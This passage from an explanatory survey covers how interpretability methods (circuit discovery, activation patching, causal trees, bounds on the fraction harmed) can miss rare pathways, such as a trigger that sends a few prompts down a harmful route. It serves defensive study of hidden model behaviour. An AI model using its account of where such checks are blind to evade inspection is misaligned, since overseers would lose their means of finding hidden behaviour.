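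The labels are less certain than the signals. One language model wrote them and another judged them, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small (31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B) had a label that passed a statistical test. Two other limits matter more for rare pathways. Franco and colleagues traced only prompts that the model answered correctly, which excludes prompts where something unusual may have gone wrong. ACC++ also doesn't trace what caused an MLP layer to write a signal, so if a rarely active neuron started the pathway, the trace would stop at that neuron's layer.

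### Circuits that fail on other versions of a task

Different signals don't prove that the circuits are incompatible, so a more direct test is to find a circuit on one version of a task and run it on another. Rai and colleagues, whose mixed circuits hid two separate tasks, also ran this test within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, with changes such as varying the number of people in a sentence or replacing names with single letters. For each variant, they found a circuit on 600 prompts, kept 5% of the edges and tested what remained on 200 new prompts.

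A lower score on another variant could be chance. Rai and colleagues therefore resampled each variant's test prompts to see how much its score fluctuated. They counted a failure only if the circuit fell short of the other variant's own circuit by more than the larger of the two variants' fluctuations. This gave 136 comparisons across three models:

| Task | Each circuit works on the other variant | Only one does | Neither does |
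|---|---|---|---|
| Two names | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Faithfulness dropped especially sharply in entity binding, where Qwen2.5-7B has to name an item from a list of boxes and their contents. The circuit for the first item has a faithfulness of 0.93 on prompts about that item, but only 0.27 on prompts about the eighth item, even though the prompts differ only in which box the question mentions.

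The seven pairs in the last column are the strongest evidence for separate mechanisms. One-way success is harder to interpret. The more general circuit may contain everything the other variant needs, as when a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama also handles two, or the two mechanisms may partly overlap. Either way, a researcher who studied only the simpler variant would get a circuit that fails on the harder one. The totals don't estimate a rate for tasks in general, because entity binding supplies 101 of the 136 pairs, each variant appears in several pairs, and repeated sequences show no failures.

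Edge overlap, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number found in either circuit, predicted these results poorly. Median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that worked in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that worked in only one, and 0.45 for pairs that failed in both.

### Different edges, same computation

Bayat Makou and colleagues give the best evidence that circuits can look different without working differently. They used a copying task in which the model sees five random words, a target word, ten distractors and the first five words again, and has to produce the target. They varied only how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control group. They drew three fresh sets of prompts for each of these five conditions and tested five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

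They used ACDC, which tests edges one by one and deletes an edge if replacing its value with the one from a corrupted prompt barely changes the output. At first sight, the results suggested specialisation. In all five models, circuits from the same band shared more edges than circuits from different bands. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits for rarer words also had more edges and reached 92% accuracy on common words, while circuits for common words reached only 72% on rarer ones.

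But in that model, two circuits from the same band had an average overlap of 0.385, compared with 0.366 for circuits from different bands. Most of the variation therefore came from repeating the search. At most 2% of the edges that appeared in only one condition were found in all three of its draws. The edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy in the models with more than 70 million parameters.

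Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the band-specific edges did anything specific. They started with the edges common to all five conditions, added those found only in one band, and measured how much accuracy improved on that band and on the others. The ratio of the two improvements is the transfer efficiency:

transfer efficiency = mean improvement on the other conditions / improvement on the edges' own condition

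Transfer efficiency would be 1 if the edges helped equally on every condition and 0 if they helped only on their own. In Pythia-1.4b, the edges added 0.756 to accuracy on their own condition and 0.733 on the others, a transfer efficiency of 0.97. In a separate experiment, researchers replaced the model's internal state on a prompt from one band with its state on a prompt from another band. The output followed the substituted state at least 94% of the time in the four larger models, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band.

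A test that finds no difference is only convincing if it can find one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt, and after the other it had to ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, disabling the later attention heads damaged copying but not the memorised rule, and disabling the later MLP layers did the reverse, so the two rules demonstrably used different parts. The same series of tests then separated the rules in all six:

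| Measure | Frequency bands, five Pythia models | Two known rules, average of six models |
|---|---|---|
| Edge overlap within a condition | 0.385 to 0.795 | 0.789 |
| Edge overlap between conditions | 0.366 to 0.763 | 0.211 |
| Transfer efficiency | 0.81 to 0.97 | −0.06 |

A smaller replication on choosing between "is" and "are" also found different edges that worked across bands. So there is good evidence that word frequency, at least, doesn't lead to separate mechanisms for copying.

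A small home advantage of 0.016 to 0.029 in accuracy remained in the copying task. It disappeared when Bayat Makou and colleagues set the removed edges to zero instead of using values from corrupted prompts, and they attribute the advantage to the ablation method. That check is weak for the three largest models because zero ablation reduced their accuracy to almost nothing. With average values instead of zeros, the advantage was not statistically significant, but transfer efficiency in Pythia-1.4b was only 0.66.

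The transfer test could also miss rare pathways. Depending on the model, a home advantage had to be at least 0.013 to 0.026 for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If 1% of the prompts in a band needed edges that no other band's circuit contained, the home advantage would be at most 0.01, and the test would probably miss it. Circuits that were interchangeable on average also disagreed on individual prompts. In the four larger models, one circuit in a pair was right and the other wrong in 7% to 22% of cases. The frequency band didn't explain these disagreements, since circuits from different bands agreed slightly more often than circuits from the same band. The study also treated each edge as present or absent at all word positions together and did not look inside components, so it can't rule out specialisation by word position or within components.

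These results are compatible with the variant tests, because Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words but kept the structure of the problem, while Rai and colleagues changed the structure, difficulty or kind of content. They do weaken any argument based on circuit structure alone. As Bayat Makou and colleagues point out, Franco and colleagues did not run their circuits for one name order on the other. The closest evidence comes from Rai and colleagues, who found no pair of variants of the two-names task in GPT-2 small whose circuits both worked on both variants. Whether the two name orders count as one mechanism or two also depends on the level of description. In both orders, the model finds the name that occurs once and copies it, but blocking the "second item" signal should disrupt only one of them.

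### Whole components and single neurons

The answer also depends on the size of the parts. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found circuits for six tasks in five models, once using whole attention heads and MLP layers as the parts and once using individual neurons. They identified the top-scoring 10% of parts for each of 1,000 prompts per task, then defined the task's circuit as all parts that were in the top 10% on at least half of the prompts.

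With EAP-IG scores, a median of 88.6% of a prompt's list was also in the task circuit when the list contained whole components, and 3.9% when it contained neurons. Hardly any neuron appeared on 85% of the prompts. A second scoring method gave medians of 78.4% and 4.5%. Judged by its components, a model seems to handle every prompt of a task in much the same way, but its neurons suggest that it does something different almost every time.

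A circuit made of whole components can't reliably show whether two prompts use the same pathway. An MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, and two prompts can use entirely different ones while the layer ranks highly for both. Li and Subramani found that component circuits were hardly specific to their tasks. Disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six task circuits, and 14 of them were MLP layers. A harmful pathway could run through the same layers as everything else without changing which components appear in the circuit.

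Neuron circuits were much more specific, with a gap of 29.4 points. But their low consistency may exaggerate how much the computation varies. These models have between about 229,000 and 350,000 neurons, so the top 10% includes at least 22,900 neurons for every prompt. If far fewer neurons matter on a given prompt, the lower-ranked ones may be mostly noise. Li and Subramani measured whether the same neurons recurred across prompts, but not whether one prompt's neurons could perform the task on another prompt. The 75 copying circuits show that these two measures can give very different results. Requiring a neuron to appear on half the prompts also excludes any neuron with a rare role, even if it is decisive when it fires.

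### Neurons with one main job

If neurons are the more informative unit, it matters whether a neuron can do one thing on ordinary text and another on a rare input. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that most neurons don't mix unrelated concepts, contrary to what interpretability researchers had long assumed. The essay treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of the poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood.

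The share of neurons that do more than one job depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the audit includes. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to voyages and steam engines in general, which could count as one job or several. Tigges and colleagues studied what neurons do within circuits and found that most neurons in their model have a single role or one that is far more important than the rest, but some have mixed roles. One of their examples is a "Colorado" neuron with a rare "Tornado" mode.

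Shone and Dunlap, working at Anthropic, instead measured what a neuron contributes to the output at a given moment. They found that it added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could add only one concept at a time and still have a second use on other inputs. The "John" neuron, for example, contributes only one thing in each of its two contexts, and an automated description of when it activates doesn't mention "John" at all.

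A neuron's output vector is fixed, so even on a rare input the neuron can only add or subtract that vector. A new use would have to come from an unfamiliar context activating the neuron, or from later components responding differently to its usual output. This should make a rare pathway easier to understand once it is active, because most of its parts would be doing recognisable things.

This doesn't make such a pathway easy to find. Researchers identify a neuron's main job only from the text they examine. Tigges and colleagues used descriptions of neurons to write text that activated them more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, so even a corpus that large doesn't contain the strongest inputs. A second use that occurs once in 100 billion tokens would have about a 90% chance of being absent from a corpus that size. A model with 300,000 neurons has 600,000 poles, so if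 2–4% of them are exceptions, there would be 12,000 to 24,000 exceptions. A rare pathway could also consist entirely of neurons that have only one job, which seldom comes up.

### Running every circuit on every group

To find out whether two groups of prompts use different mechanisms, a researcher has to run each group's circuit on the other group, whatever the edges look like. Bayat Makou and colleagues and Rai and colleagues use versions of the same procedure:

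1. Draw at least two separate samples of prompts from each group and find a circuit on each sample.
2. Run every circuit on new prompts from every group, keeping only the edges that the search selected.
3. Compare the loss between groups with the loss between two samples of the same group.

If circuits found on different groups of prompts have different edges but score well on each other's prompts, the difference in edges is an artefact of the search. The groups use different mechanisms if each circuit scores well only on prompts from its own group. In the experiment with two known rules, circuits kept 99.9% of their accuracy on a fresh sample from the same condition, but chose the correct one of two answers with an accuracy of only 0.577 on the other rule. The circuits compared should also be similar in size. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute their one-sided results for rare and common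 words to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, which contained most of the edges that common words needed.

The result depends on how the prompts are grouped, as it does with a worst-group average. Suppose a trigger sends 1% of prompts down another pathway, and those prompts are spread evenly over five groups. Each group's circuit then fails on 1% of the prompts in every group, so it scores the same on the other groups as on its own, and the test finds no difference.

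## What averages can and cannot say about a single input

Statisticians have long known, mostly from trials of medical treatments and social programmes, that an average can hide a few unusual cases. They have also worked out, in their theory of cause and effect, exactly what group averages leave unknown about an individual. Part of that uncertainty disappears for a neural network, because a researcher can run the same prompt twice.

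### Two potential outcomes

In the theory, every person has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it. The individual effect is Y(1) − Y(0), and the average effect is the mean of the individual effects over a population.

In the textbook section *8.2 Problem of causal inference*, a patient named Joyce would live another four years with the standard treatment but only one year after a new kind of surgery, so the surgery's effect on her is −3 years. But if she gets the standard treatment, her doctors never learn how long she would have lived after surgery. They couldn't find out by operating on her later, because her health would have changed by then, or by operating on other patients, because they differ from her. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this inability to observe both outcomes for the same subject the fundamental problem of causal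 inference.

A randomised trial can still measure the average effect. Random assignment makes the treated group a fair sample of everyone's Y(1) and the untreated group a fair sample of everyone's Y(0), so the difference between the group means estimates the mean of Y(1) − Y(0). The average effect is identifiable, meaning that enough data would determine it uniquely, but the individual effects are not, because no amount of data shows which Y(1) belongs with which Y(0).

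### Bounds on the fraction harmed

*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) works out how much a trial reveals about the share of people a treatment harms. Each outcome is either a success (1) or a failure (0), and the treatment harms a person who would succeed without it and fail with it.

Suppose half of the people succeed in both arms of the trial, so the average effect is zero. The treatment must then help exactly as many people as it harms, but that number could be anything from none to half of the population:

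| Share of people who | Treatment affects nobody | Outcomes are independent | Treatment affects everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| succeed either way | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| fail either way | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| benefit | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| suffer harm | 0% | 25% | 50% |

All three populations produce the same trial data. Observable features of the people, such as age, can narrow the range. Let X stand for those features, let μ(X,0) and μ(X,1) be the success rates without and with the treatment among people who share them, and let τ(X) = μ(X,1) − μ(X,0). The fraction harmed then lies between

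lower bound = −E[min(τ(X), 0)]

upper bound = E[min(μ(X,0), 1 − μ(X,1))]

where E is the average over the population. If the success rate in a group falls from 70% to 60%, the treatment must have harmed at least 10% of the group. It can't have harmed more than 40%, because only 40% fail with the treatment. Kallus proved that these bounds are sharp: every value between them is compatible with the data, so a narrower range requires extra assumptions.

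Now suppose the population with 50% success in both arms consists of two equally large groups that a researcher can tell apart. One has a success rate of 90% in both arms and the other a rate of 10%. The treatment can harm at most 10% of each group, because only 10% of the first group fail with the treatment and only 10% of the second would succeed without it. The upper bound on harm for the whole population therefore falls from 50% to 10%, although the overall averages have not changed. The lower bound is still zero.

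The two bounds meet only if, in practically every observable group, everyone has the same outcome in at least one arm. Otherwise, an exact answer requires an assumption. Kawakami and Tian (2026), in *Identification and Bounding of Joint Expectation over Potential Outcomes*, study the assumption that anyone who would do better than another person without the treatment would do at least as well as that person with it. For outcomes that are either success or failure, they show that this amounts to assuming that the treatment harms nobody or helps nobody. In the example with 50% in both arms, the fraction harmed would then be zero, but only because the assumption rules out every other value.

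Kawakami and Tian also give sharp bounds on the spread of individual effects for numerical outcomes. If half of the patients in each arm of a trial live for two years and half for eight, the typical size of an individual effect (its root mean square) could be anything from zero to six years.

### The worst-affected fraction

Another way to describe harm is the mean effect on the worst-affected fraction α of the population, such as the worst 10%. For success-or-failure outcomes, this depends only on α, the fraction harmed h and the average effect, ATE. If b is the fraction that benefits, then ATE = b − h. The formula follows from filling the fraction α with the worst-affected people first:

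1. If α is no larger than h, everyone in it suffers harm, and the mean effect is −1.
2. If α is larger than h, the fraction also takes in people whom the treatment doesn't affect. They add nothing to the total, so the mean is −h/α.
3. If α is larger than 1 − b, the harmed and unaffected people are not enough to fill it. The remaining α − (1 − b) consists of people who benefit, and the mean is [−h + α − (1 − b)]/α. Since b − h = ATE, this equals 1 − (1 − ATE)/α.

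In each case, the correct expression is the largest of the three, so

mean effect on the worst-affected α = max{−1, −h/α, 1 − (1 − ATE)/α}

The last term of the lemma appears in Kallus's paper as 1 − (ATE − 1)/α, with a sign reversed. For an average effect of 0 and α = 0.5, the printed term would give a mean effect of 3, although no individual effect can exceed 1. The proof in the paper's appendix leads to the version above.

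Because h is usually unknown, so is the mean effect on the worst-affected people. With 50% success in both arms, the mean effect on the worst-affected 20% could be anything from −1 to 0. Splitting the population into the 90% and 10% groups shows that h is at most 0.1, which narrows the range to −0.5 to 0.

### Running the same prompt twice

A patient can't go back and take the other treatment, but a network can process the same prompt again. Running it doesn't change its weights. A researcher can run a prompt once normally and once with a head ablated, and see both potential outcomes:

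effect on prompt x = metric on x with the intervention − metric on x without it

Circuit research already computes effects for individual inputs. In one task from *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), a prompt lists pairs of opposites, such as "hot" and "cold", and the model has to give the opposite of "clean". A corrupted prompt breaks the pattern by pairing unrelated words. A head's effect on a corrupted prompt is the change in the probability of "dirty" when the head's output is replaced with its mean over clean prompts. The paper then averages these effects over prompts and datasets. A researcher who wants the individual effects can save them before the averaging step, without any extra runs.

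The two runs must be identical apart from the intervention. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of models that use a word after being told not to, checked this with a patching run that patched nothing, which reproduced the original probability exactly. Small rounding differences can still arise if the computer groups prompts differently. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026), Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan measured these differences by repeating their experiments in reverse order and in batches of 7 instead of 16. They found that the differences mattered only for very small effects.

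Suppose a model succeeds on 500 of 1,000 prompts with a certain head and on 500 without it. Based on these two averages alone, the fraction harmed could be anywhere from 0% to 50%. A researcher who has run every prompt both ways can count the prompts that went from success to failure. If there are 30, the fraction harmed is exactly 3% on these prompts, and the researcher knows which 30 to examine.

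A researcher can also compute the mean over the worst-affected prompts without a formula, by sorting the effects and averaging the largest losses. In the earlier example, where an edge matters on only one prompt in 1,000, the mean loss is 0.5 logits over the worst 1% of prompts and 5 logits over the worst 0.1%.

### Sampled text

For the same input, a network's logits are the same on every run, apart from rounding, but chat systems usually choose each token at random according to its probability. Suppose a model is equally likely to give a safe or a harmful reply, and an intervention has no effect. If the runs with and without the intervention use separate random numbers, one reply will still be safe and the other harmful in half of all pairs. In a quarter of all pairs, the intervention will seem to have turned a safe reply into a harmful one.

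The solution is to use the same random numbers in both runs. One way to do this is the Gumbel-max trick, in which the sampler adds a random number g to the logit of each token and outputs the token with the highest total:

chosen token = the token i with the largest value of logit_i + g_i

The Gumbel-max trick adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each token's logit and picks the token with the highest total, which selects every token with exactly the probability that the model gives it. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) describes the trick as a way to preserve and replay the randomness. Suppose an intervention raises the logit of the harmful reply by 0.4, which raises its probability from 50% to about 60%. If the runs with and without the intervention share random numbers, about 10% of draws switch from safe to harmful and none switch back. If they use separate random numbers, about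 30% appear to switch to harmful and 20% to safe.

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) extends this to text whose random numbers nobody stored. Its algorithm infers random numbers that could have produced the text, then reruns the generation with those numbers and an altered model. In experiments with this method, common interventions had considerable side effects. Stored numbers are preferable where they exist, because many different sets could have produced the same text.

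The token probabilities alone don't determine which draws switch. A different sampler could have the same probabilities in each run but link the runs differently, so that many more replies switch in both directions. This is the classical problem again, but a researcher with the sampler's code and random seed can solve it by rerunning that sampler. For a single token, comparing the probabilities directly is often simpler.

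### Counterfactual claims about one run

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, are more sceptical about claims on single cases. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions, which runs from associations to the effects of interventions to counterfactuals. Counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. They argue that interpretability research mostly provides evidence about interventions, and that counterfactual claims "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision".

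In one of their examples, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The question is what it would have produced if its activations in layer 5 had been those for "The Colosseum is in". Pearl's recipe for answering such questions has three steps:

1. Abduction: infer from the actual case all the background factors that shaped it.
2. Action: change the variable in question, here the activations in layer 5.
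3. Prediction: compute the new outcome with the background factors held fixed.

Rerunning the prompt with the Colosseum activations in layer 5 answers the question. According to Joshi and colleagues, activation patching carries out the action but lacks the structural model that the other two steps need. That is true for most systems outside a computer, but a network's code specifies how each layer depends on the earlier ones, so it can serve as the structural model. The background factors are the prompt, the weights and the random seed, and a researcher with access to the network has all of them. By contrast, nobody knows everything about Joyce's body that affects how long she will live.

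The same applies to Joshi and colleagues' example about necessity. They point out that an average change after patching some components doesn't show that ablating them would have changed the output on one particular prompt. Running that prompt once with the components ablated would show whether it does. They leave open the question of when patching coincides with a counterfactual in transformers. It does at least when the counterfactual question specifies the prompt, the components and the exact replacement values.

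Their scepticism is better justified for claims about concepts. Whether a model would have refused a request if it had recognised the danger depends on which activations amount to recognising danger, and rerunning the model can't settle that. Running one prompt also doesn't show that the same components matter on other prompts, or that they are the only ones that could have produced the output. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. Language models did most of the classification, with human oversight.

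### Untested prompts and other replacement values

Rerunning a model with an intervention gives the exact effect only for the prompts that are run. For all other prompts, researchers have to rely on statistics. If an intervention harms none of 1,000 prompts drawn at random from the input distribution, they can be 95% confident that it harms less than 0.3% of that distribution. Confidence bounds on a circuit's mean fidelity also hold only for the distribution the prompts came from.

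Grouping similar prompts can help with prediction, and methods such as causal trees search for groups whose effects differ from one another. But a group's average, like the overall average, doesn't capture the variation between individuals in the group, as Kawakami and Tian stress.

An individual effect also depends on the replacement value. Different kinds of ablation can give different numbers for the same head on the same prompt, and all of them can be correct because each measures the effect of a different replacement.

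*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the source of replacement values can matter in GPT-2 small on the task with two names. The paper first took these values from prompts with three different names, so that no name appeared twice. Head 5 in layer 5 ranked second of 144 heads when they were replaced one at a time in the clean run. It fell outside the top 26 when the values came from prompts that only swapped the two names. It is an induction head, one of several kinds that help detect the repeated name, and swapping the names still leaves a repeated name in the prompt.

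### Interactions between components

Even with a fixed prompt and a fixed replacement, a component's effect depends on what the rest of the network is doing. Heimersheim and Nanda's toy example with components A, B and C already showed that the direction of patching matters. Vaidyanathan and colleagues turn the difference between the two directions into a measurement, using four runs:

restoring effect = (corrupted run with the head's clean output) − (corrupted run)

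removal effect = (clean run) − (clean run with the head's corrupted output)

interaction = removal effect − restoring effect

For head 9 in layer 9, the most important name mover, the restoring effect averages 2.575 logits and the removal effect 0.294, so the interaction is −2.281. The head ranks first by restoring effect and twelfth by removal effect. It can change the output a great deal when the rest of the network is processing the corrupted prompt, but removing it on the clean prompt changes little.

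The restoring and removal rankings miss different heads. Four backup heads that behave like name movers rank between 4th and 12th by restoring effect but between 15th and 128th by removal effect. Nine heads that help detect the repeated name all rank in the top 26 by removal effect, but only one does by restoring effect, because the corrupted prompt contains no repeated name.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is zero if the later layers respond purely additively to the two changes. Otherwise, its possible size grows with the difference between the clean and corrupted activations. Very similar prompts therefore tend to produce small interactions, but they also leave more of the network's mechanisms unchanged.

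*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) gives a numerical example in which either of two components is sufficient to change a network's decision, but neither is necessary. Suppose the network outputs yes if a score is above zero. The score starts at −1, and each component adds 1.5 on one prompt and nothing on another. On the first prompt the score is 2, and ablating either component lowers it to 0.5, so the answer is still yes. On the second prompt the score is −1, and patching in either component raises it to 0.5, which changes the answer to yes.

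Interactions also arise between components that a researcher ablates together:

loss from ablating A and B = loss from ablating A + loss from ablating B + cross-interaction

In GPT-2 small, ablating the 26 heads of the published circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.75 on average, and ablating the other 118 heads lowers it by 1.44. Ablating all 144 lowers it by 3.68, which is less than the sum of the two losses (6.19) and even less than the loss from ablating the circuit alone. Ablating all the heads also lowers it by less than ablating the circuit alone on 860 of 1,000 individual prompt pairs. The heads outside the circuit help when the circuit is intact but push the model towards the wrong name when the circuit is ablated.

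A single head's effect can reverse sign in the same way. Head 2 in layer 11, a backup head, lowers the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model but raises it by 0.24 once the name movers are ablated. Scores for one head at a time can't reveal this. A researcher can test any chosen combination of heads on any prompt, but can't test them all, because 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 groups of three, and about 2 × 10^43 combinations in total.

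### States that single-site patching never reaches

Kadu and colleagues describe the missing information geometrically. Suppose head A feeds into head B, and the numbers a and b summarise their outputs. Each state of the two heads is then a point (a, b) on a plane. Patching A changes a, and B recomputes its output. If b changes linearly with a, the resulting points lie on the line b = ma + c. Patching B changes b but leaves a at its original value a₀, so those points lie on the vertical line a = a₀. Single-site patching, which changes one component at a time, produces only points on these two lines, or arms.

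Any explanation of how the heads affect the output can therefore include an extra term that is zero on both arms:

g = (a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

For example, let a₀ = 1 and b = 2a, so the normal state is a = 1, b = 2. One hypothesis is that the logit difference equals b, and another is that it equals b + 3(a − 1)(b − 2a). Changing only B keeps a = 1, and changing A while letting B respond keeps b = 2a. The added term is zero in both cases, so the hypotheses agree on every single-site experiment. But at a = 0, b = 2, the first predicts 2 and the second predicts −4, which would reverse the model's answer. To reach that point, a researcher has to change A while holding B at its original output.

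Single-site patching with straight arms leaves a larger share of a hypothesis undetermined as the number of components grows. If the hypothesis can be any cubic polynomial in two components, a and b, it has 10 coefficients, and patching determines only 7 independent combinations of them, which leaves 30% of the dimensions undetermined. With five components, patching determines 16 combinations of 56 coefficients, which leaves 71.4% undetermined.

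These percentages apply to idealised straight-line connections. Kadu and colleagues prove that normalisation layers hide only polynomials of degree five or higher, and that the softmax and gated connections they analysed hide none. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, single-site patching always had some sensitivity to a cubic term, but it often gave only weak evidence about the term g. In 171 runs, the mean square of g was more than ten times larger when they patched both sites at once.

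Kadu and colleagues tested whether real heads have a large interaction of this kind, using the connection from S-inhibition heads to name movers in GPT-2 small. They measured the name mover's effect with the S-inhibition head's normal output and with a replacement, then subtracted one from the other. The difference is zero if the effect is the same in both cases.

In the median run, the name mover's effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size (the root mean square over 256 states). Single states could deviate more, and the largest change within a run had a median of 17.4%. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts met its two criteria for a small interaction in all eight sentence templates. The planned comparison with heads that have no known role in the task was inconclusive because most of their interactions were too small to distinguish reliably from rounding noise. Kadu and colleagues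 treat the whole result as exploratory.

The finding is compatible with the interaction of −2.281 that Vaidyanathan and colleagues report for a name mover. They switched the entire rest of the network from one prompt to another, whereas Kadu and colleagues changed a single S-inhibition head and forced the name mover to produce a fixed output. The Kadu test therefore leaves out the main way S-inhibition heads are thought to work, which is by changing where the name mover attends. It also covered only ordinary prompts of one task, so it provides no evidence about pathways that such prompts don't activate.

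Kadu and colleagues could not have inferred the small interaction from single-site data. When they fitted a cubic model to those data and used it to predict the missing measurements, its median error was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for predicting zero. The direct measurement took two additional runs per state.

### Pathways that only an intervention activates

An intervention can also put a network into a state that no real input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, found such states with three common methods. The altered activations were further from the natural ones than natural activations were from each other.

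They show the possible consequences with a tiny network that has three units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive. The network assigns an input to class A if the units' outputs add up to more than zero, and otherwise to class B. To turn B into A, the intervention adds the average difference between the two classes to the activations that feed these units:

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
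|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A example | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A example | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B example | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B example after the intervention | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B example after the intervention | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention succeeds on both B examples, but the first changes class only because the intervention activates unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. The network doesn't normally use this pathway, so success on both examples doesn't confirm that the class difference controls the decision.

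The side effects may also stay hidden until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a context variable and a class C. After the intervention, the network classifies the first B example as A when the variable is below 0.75, but as C when it is between 0.75 and 1. Without the intervention, no value below 1 leads to C. A researcher who tested only values below 0.75 would miss this side effect.

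An unnatural state isn't misleading if later layers don't use the unnatural part of the activation, because that part then has no influence on the output. Grant and colleagues also trained interventions to keep activations closer to natural ones, which reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy. They caution that a smaller divergence doesn't guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive.

Patching results are ambiguous for rare pathways. If patching a head produces harmful output through neurons that were silent on every tested prompt, some trigger may activate that pathway, or no input may be able to. The patched run shows what the network does in that state, but not whether any prompt can put it there. To settle this, a researcher has to find such a prompt or show that none exists.

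### Several explanations for the same behaviour

Exact effects still don't guarantee a unique explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour and several interpretations of the same circuit. Different algorithms also matched the same network's internal states, and a single algorithm could match different parts of those states.

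More than one explanation met the field's usual criteria. Untested inputs are unlikely to be the reason, since a logical function of three variables, for example, has only eight possible inputs. The effect of a given intervention on a given prompt is thus identifiable, but the explanation built from many such effects may not be.

Choosing between two explanations makes no difference to safety if they make the same predictions for every possible input and intervention, but it matters if they agree only on the tests researchers have run. For example, if only one explanation includes a pathway for a trigger, both will fit perfectly as long as the trigger is absent. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. More prompts of the same kind would not separate the explanations, so a researcher has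 to look for an input or a combination of interventions for which their predictions differ.

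## Searching for groups of prompts that share a mechanism

A researcher who runs 1,000 prompts with and without a head can list the 30 that fail without it. The list doesn't show what those prompts have in common, or which untested prompts belong with them. For that, the researcher has to sort prompts into groups that the network handles in the same way. Three families of search can help, two of which come from outside interpretability:

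| Search | What goes in | What the search optimises | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal tree | Known features of each case, its treatment and its outcome | Differences in effect between groups, minus a penalty for noisy estimates | Rules that define groups, and an average effect for each |
| Slice discovery | Inputs, correct answers and the model's predictions | Clusters of similar inputs with similar errors | Sets of inputs on which the model does badly, sometimes with a description |
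| Attribution clustering | A score for every edge on every prompt | Similarity between the prompts in a cluster | Clusters of prompts, and a circuit for each |

### Causal trees and honest estimation

A causal tree splits cases by covariates, which are features known before the treatment. A patient's covariates might include age and weight, and a prompt's might include its length, its language and whether it mentions a date. The algorithm starts with all cases in one group and tries dividing them at every cut-off of every covariate. It makes the split that most improves its criterion, repeats the search within each new group, and then removes splits that fail cross-validation. Finally, it estimates one effect for each remaining group, called a leaf.

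The estimate is too extreme if researchers use the same data to choose the split and measure the effect. Suppose the effect of ablating an edge varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1 logit, and this variation is unrelated to any of the 500 recorded features. If each feature occurs in 20 of 1,000 prompts, the gap in mean effect between prompts with and without it has a standard error of about 0.23 logits. The largest of the 500 gaps will typically be about three standard errors, or 0.7 logits. A tree that splits on that feature will show a sizeable difference even though the feature is unrelated to the effect.

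Athey and Imbens (2015), in *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, solve this with what they call honest estimation. One sample determines the splits, and a separate sample provides the effect in each leaf. In the example, the gap would average zero on the second sample. Their criterion also takes into account that small leaves will give noisy estimates:

value of a partition = average of (leaf effect)² − average variance of the estimated leaf effects

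If a split isolates a fraction q of the cases, and their effect differs from the rest by d, the first term rises by q(1 − q)d². Isolating one prompt in 1,000 with an effect of 5 logits adds about 0.025, as much as splitting the prompts in half along a feature that changes the effect by 0.32 logits. Squaring the difference gives more weight to rare prompts with large effects. In a plain average, the prompts in this example would add only 0.005. But the second sample also has to contain members of the group, and a single unusual prompt can't be in both samples.

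A researcher can run each prompt through a network both with and without an intervention, so an ordinary regression tree fitted to the measured individual effects would be enough. The researcher still needs a second sample because samples of prompts differ by chance. But new prompts are usually much easier to obtain than new patients, so the researcher may be able to generate the second sample instead of setting aside half of the first.

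### How large a subgroup difference has to be

In *Co-Supervised Tree Synthesis for Interpretable Subgroup Identification and Honest Treatment Effect Inference*, Kuriabov, Tong and Li (2026) re-analysed a trial of 2,139 HIV patients. They compared the 532 patients who took only the drug zidovudine with the 1,607 in the other three arms. On average, the other treatments improved the count of CD4 immune cells by 50.4 cells per cubic millimetre after 20 weeks. In a joint test, they found no sign that any of 12 baseline covariates changed the effect (p = 0.44).

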